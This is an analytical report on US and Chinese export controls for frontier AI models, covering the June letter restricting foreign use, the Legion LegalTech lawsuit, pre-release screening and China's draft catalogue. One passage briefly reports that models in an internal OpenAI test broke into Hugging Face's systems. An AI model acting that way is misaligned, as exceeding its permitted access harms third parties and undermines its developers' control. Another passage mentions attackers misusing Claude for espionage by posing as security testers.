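Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Frontier AI fits that description well. But the same part of ECRA requires officials to consider foreign development of a technology and a control's effect on American research. Since no other department reviewed the letter and Commerce published no criteria, outsiders can't tell how carefully Commerce considered these factors.

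The legal definition of "technology" is also a problem because it covers only information necessary for making or using something else. Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify anything for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is necessary. People can use a general-purpose model to write an exploit, but they wrote exploits before such models existed.

Rozenshtein suggests a partial answer. The control list already covers some equipment and software for attacking computers, so a model's instructions for making or using these could count as controlled technology. That argument works for some of the model's answers but is much less convincing for the rest, such as a recipe or a letter to a landlord.

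BIS can require a licence for particular exports under section 744.22(b) if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The June letter applied to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, including people who were obviously not the intended target, such as a developer in Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this.

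The government could reply that spies hide their identities, and that one in Shanghai can open an account that appears to belong to a business in Toronto. The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 claimed to be testing computer defences. This is a good reason to scrutinise more than the users who admit to being in China, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online service.

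### Is using a model an export?

The legal argument depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities, which would affect very different groups of people:

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good, because the weights are a distinct piece of technology |
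| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with cyber attacks | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor, because BIS has not usually treated the online use of software as an export |

Anthropic described the order as covering any use. According to Mayer Brown, the letter treated access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, as a "release" of controlled technology. But BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the opposite conclusion. They were still on its website, and much of the industry relied on them. Under their reasoning, using Fable 5 from Canada involved no export, because customers could not download the model's weights.

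The government can answer that the opinions were never a general policy. It can also argue that an AI model, unlike an online payroll program, can send back working attack code, and that export law covers information that crosses a border. But if Anthropic could reliably block such answers, there would be little reason to cut off users who asked for something else. A complete ban therefore makes sense only as a precaution against weak safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how weak Anthropic's were.

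The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, suggests that many members thought BIS lacked power over remote use, though legislators also write bills to remove doubt. The November rule on rented computing power is better evidence because it regulates the export of the chips. BIS could have regulated the remote use directly if it had been confident of its reasoning in June.

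A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. Legion argued that no classification on the control list covers access to an AI model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the order went beyond what ECRA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

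Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules. She was speaking for her client, but she had a point, because the case ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export and Commerce could rely on the same reasoning in another letter.

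### Screening models before release

The government faces fewer legal problems when a company agrees to limit access before releasing a model. On 26 June another AI developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released its new models only to a "small group of trusted partners". It had shown officials what the models could do and told them who the partners were, and it limited the release at their request. The company called this a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks.

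Mayer Brown describes the executive order of 2 June as creating a mechanism for voluntary cooperation, while Woodward and Rogoyski describe a standing process for government review before release. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a standing process can be voluntary. The process was probably not finished in June, because the developer that limited its release on 26 June said it was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

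After 12 June, cooperation also looked less voluntary, because any company that refused a request knew it might receive a letter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have given the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. This screening does much less damage than a sudden shutdown, since nobody yet depends on the model. But a foreign hospital or small security company that is left out may have no rule to cite and no one to appeal to.

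Mayer Brown suggests a more regular alternative, in which BIS could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. All developers would then know where the limit was. But BIS would have to find a better measure of danger than training computation, or accept that measure's weaknesses.

Screening and licensing do not cover what companies do with their own models. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were in an internal OpenAI test, so an export licence would have made no difference to that accident. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how developers contain the models they are running.

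### What allies and defenders lost

Companies and government offices in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning, and usually without any right to compensation. Some businesses that used the models in their daily work had to stop in the middle of a task. Their contingency plans covered a supplier's failure, but not an order from the supplier's government to cut off service. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

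The shutdown also affected people who protect computers, for whom AI can be very useful. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google got it fixed before they could use it. In an IBM survey cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security lost over $2 million less per breach on average. Some of that difference may be due to bigger security budgets, and the survey wasn't limited to frontier models.

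The exemption of 26 June helped American defenders first. The partners in Anthropic's announcement were American organisations, so a power company in France or a hospital in Britain still had to wait. Even so, nineteen days without the newest models probably did little direct harm to security. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe the danger as a future one, since most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords.

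Woodward and Rogoyski are more worried about how other countries will respond. If Washington can withdraw a model at any time, even its allies have a reason to look for alternatives, as Europe did when it built Galileo rather than depend on GPS. They draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how a state that controls the centre of a global network can cut others off and watch what passes through it.

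In AI, the first power can undermine the second. If users switch to models they run themselves, American companies can no longer monitor them for misuse, which is how Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign.

Very few countries can afford to train their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing centres, and open-weight models on a country's own hardware. The last option became more attractive in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The June letter gave foreign buyers a good reason to consider it, but did not cause the release, since Moonshot must have been developing the model long before then.

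It is too early to know how many of them will switch. The comparison with GPS suggests that countries will pay a lot for independence, but those that rely on Chinese models are only changing suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might restrict future models too, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests.

### China's draft list

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category, and they need a licence to export those in its restricted category. Of the proposed additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

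Some of the proposed bans are narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes bans on the core technology of models trained with sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government functions. According to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ban on agents applies only to high-performance ones that are "specially or mainly" for such uses. These bans look more like secrecy rules than restrictions on ordinary commercial AI, since a company that had built an agent for the Chinese military would hardly expect to sell it abroad even without a ban.

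The entries on hacking could have wider effects. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and would require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. It is sensible to try to treat attackers and defenders differently, but a good general-purpose model may be able to do both tasks. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the same difficulty with intrusion software. The Commerce Ministry says most of the 40 entries contain specific technical measures, which should help companies classify their products.

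央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) contains the ministry spokesperson's explanation of the rules. What matters is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that contains such technology, this leads to different treatment for different ways of doing business:

- **Online use.** The controls do not apply when foreigners use the model through an API, a website, an app or an online software service. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the rules.
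- **Installation abroad.** A Chinese company needs a licence to install the model on servers in another country. If it uses its own overseas cloud, it may qualify for an automatic licence, which officials grant more or less as soon as the company files.
- **Open release.** A company that publishes restricted AI technology also gets an automatic licence. Technology that is already public is outside the controls.

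Some other activities would also qualify for automatic licences, including joint research abroad and having chips made in foreign factories. The ministry promised extra help for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. A country's relations with Beijing could therefore affect how easily it gets Chinese AI technology, much as America's closest allies had better access to chips under the Diffusion Rule.

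The Chinese draft's automatic licence for open release is stricter than the American exemption for published technology, because a company would have to tell the government before publishing restricted technology. Officials would then know about important open releases in advance, and they could make the licences harder to get if they changed their minds about openness.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the revision as the latest move to limit transfers of technology that China considers vital to its competition with the United States. Both descriptions can be true, since China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and now has more AI technology that rivals would like to have.

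### Registration and the first two companies

The list is only a draft, but a temporary registration rule took effect the day the ministries announced it. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or lets a foreign owner take control of it. The company has to name the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The rule also covers deals already under way.

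As in the United States, exporters have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The ministry can also issue a notice requiring registration in other situations. Such a notice is weaker than an is-informed letter because it requires registration rather than permission, but it lets officials act just as quickly.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval. "Approval" may be too strong, since the ministries' announcement requires only registration. Both companies already did business abroad, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

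The announcement seems intended to reassure customers. Yuyuan Tantian said that AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad (财联社, *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). The founder of a Chinese start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the limits were, which made them cautious abroad.

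Two well-known companies registered within six days, so the procedure can be quick when the government wants it to be. Their registrations are weak evidence of how officials would treat an unknown company or a model that was unusually good at hacking.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. They could finish it before 2027 and issue guidance afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Companies have to keep registering until the final list takes effect.

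### Controlling use and controlling transfer

The American letter and the Chinese draft treat some of the same activities in nearly opposite ways:

| Activity | US letter of 12 June | Chinese draft, for a model with restricted technology |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer asks the model a question online | Licence | No licence |
| A foreign company installs the model on its own servers | Licence | Licence |
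| The developer runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Licence | Often an automatic licence |
| A foreign employee works on the model at the developer's home office | Licence, until the exemption for Mythos 5 | Probably no licence, since the technology stays in the country |
| The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | Unclear, since published technology is normally outside the EAR | Automatic licence |

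Part of the explanation is how companies in each country distribute their models. Anthropic kept the weights of its best models on its own servers and sold access to them, so cutting off access was the only way to keep foreigners from using them. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so the Chinese government would gain little by blocking foreigners from a model's website if they could download the model and run it themselves. The government also wants Chinese AI companies to win customers abroad.

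The two designs deal with different dangers. A criminal who wants help with a cyber attack only needs to use a model. The American letter could stop that, at least on Anthropic's service, while the Chinese draft would let anyone abroad use a restricted model online and leave the developer to refuse dangerous requests. A foreign company that wants to build its own models will look for training methods and system designs. The Chinese draft could cover the sale of such know-how, which American companies can usually send abroad without a licence. But the draft would not stop a foreign company from using a model online and collecting its answers for distillation.

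Transfers are easier to supervise than use, because a licensing deal has a contract, a price and a known recipient. Complying with the Chinese rules requires a company to know where its technology is going, while complying with the American letter required Anthropic to know the nationality of every user. Anthropic chose to shut down instead. A dishonest Chinese company could still send a file abroad without registering, and officials would have little chance of noticing, so the Chinese approach would probably work best for honest companies, which the government has the least reason to worry about.

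Beijing's approach has also been more predictable so far. The ministries published a draft, explained it and asked for comments, although they made registration compulsory the same day. Commerce gave Anthropic's customers no notice. Supporters of the June letter could fairly say that an emergency leaves no time for public comment. If officials believed that attackers could use Fable 5 as a weapon, waiting a month would have been hard to defend. But urgency is a poor excuse for the lack of published criteria, because Commerce could have written them in advance.

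Whether a model is open or hosted may matter more to a foreign customer than which country made it. A Brazilian bank that rents a model from Anthropic or DeepSeek could lose access if that company's government changes its policy. If the bank has downloaded DeepSeek's weights, nobody can switch off that copy, but the Chinese government may be able to decide whether the bank gets the next version.
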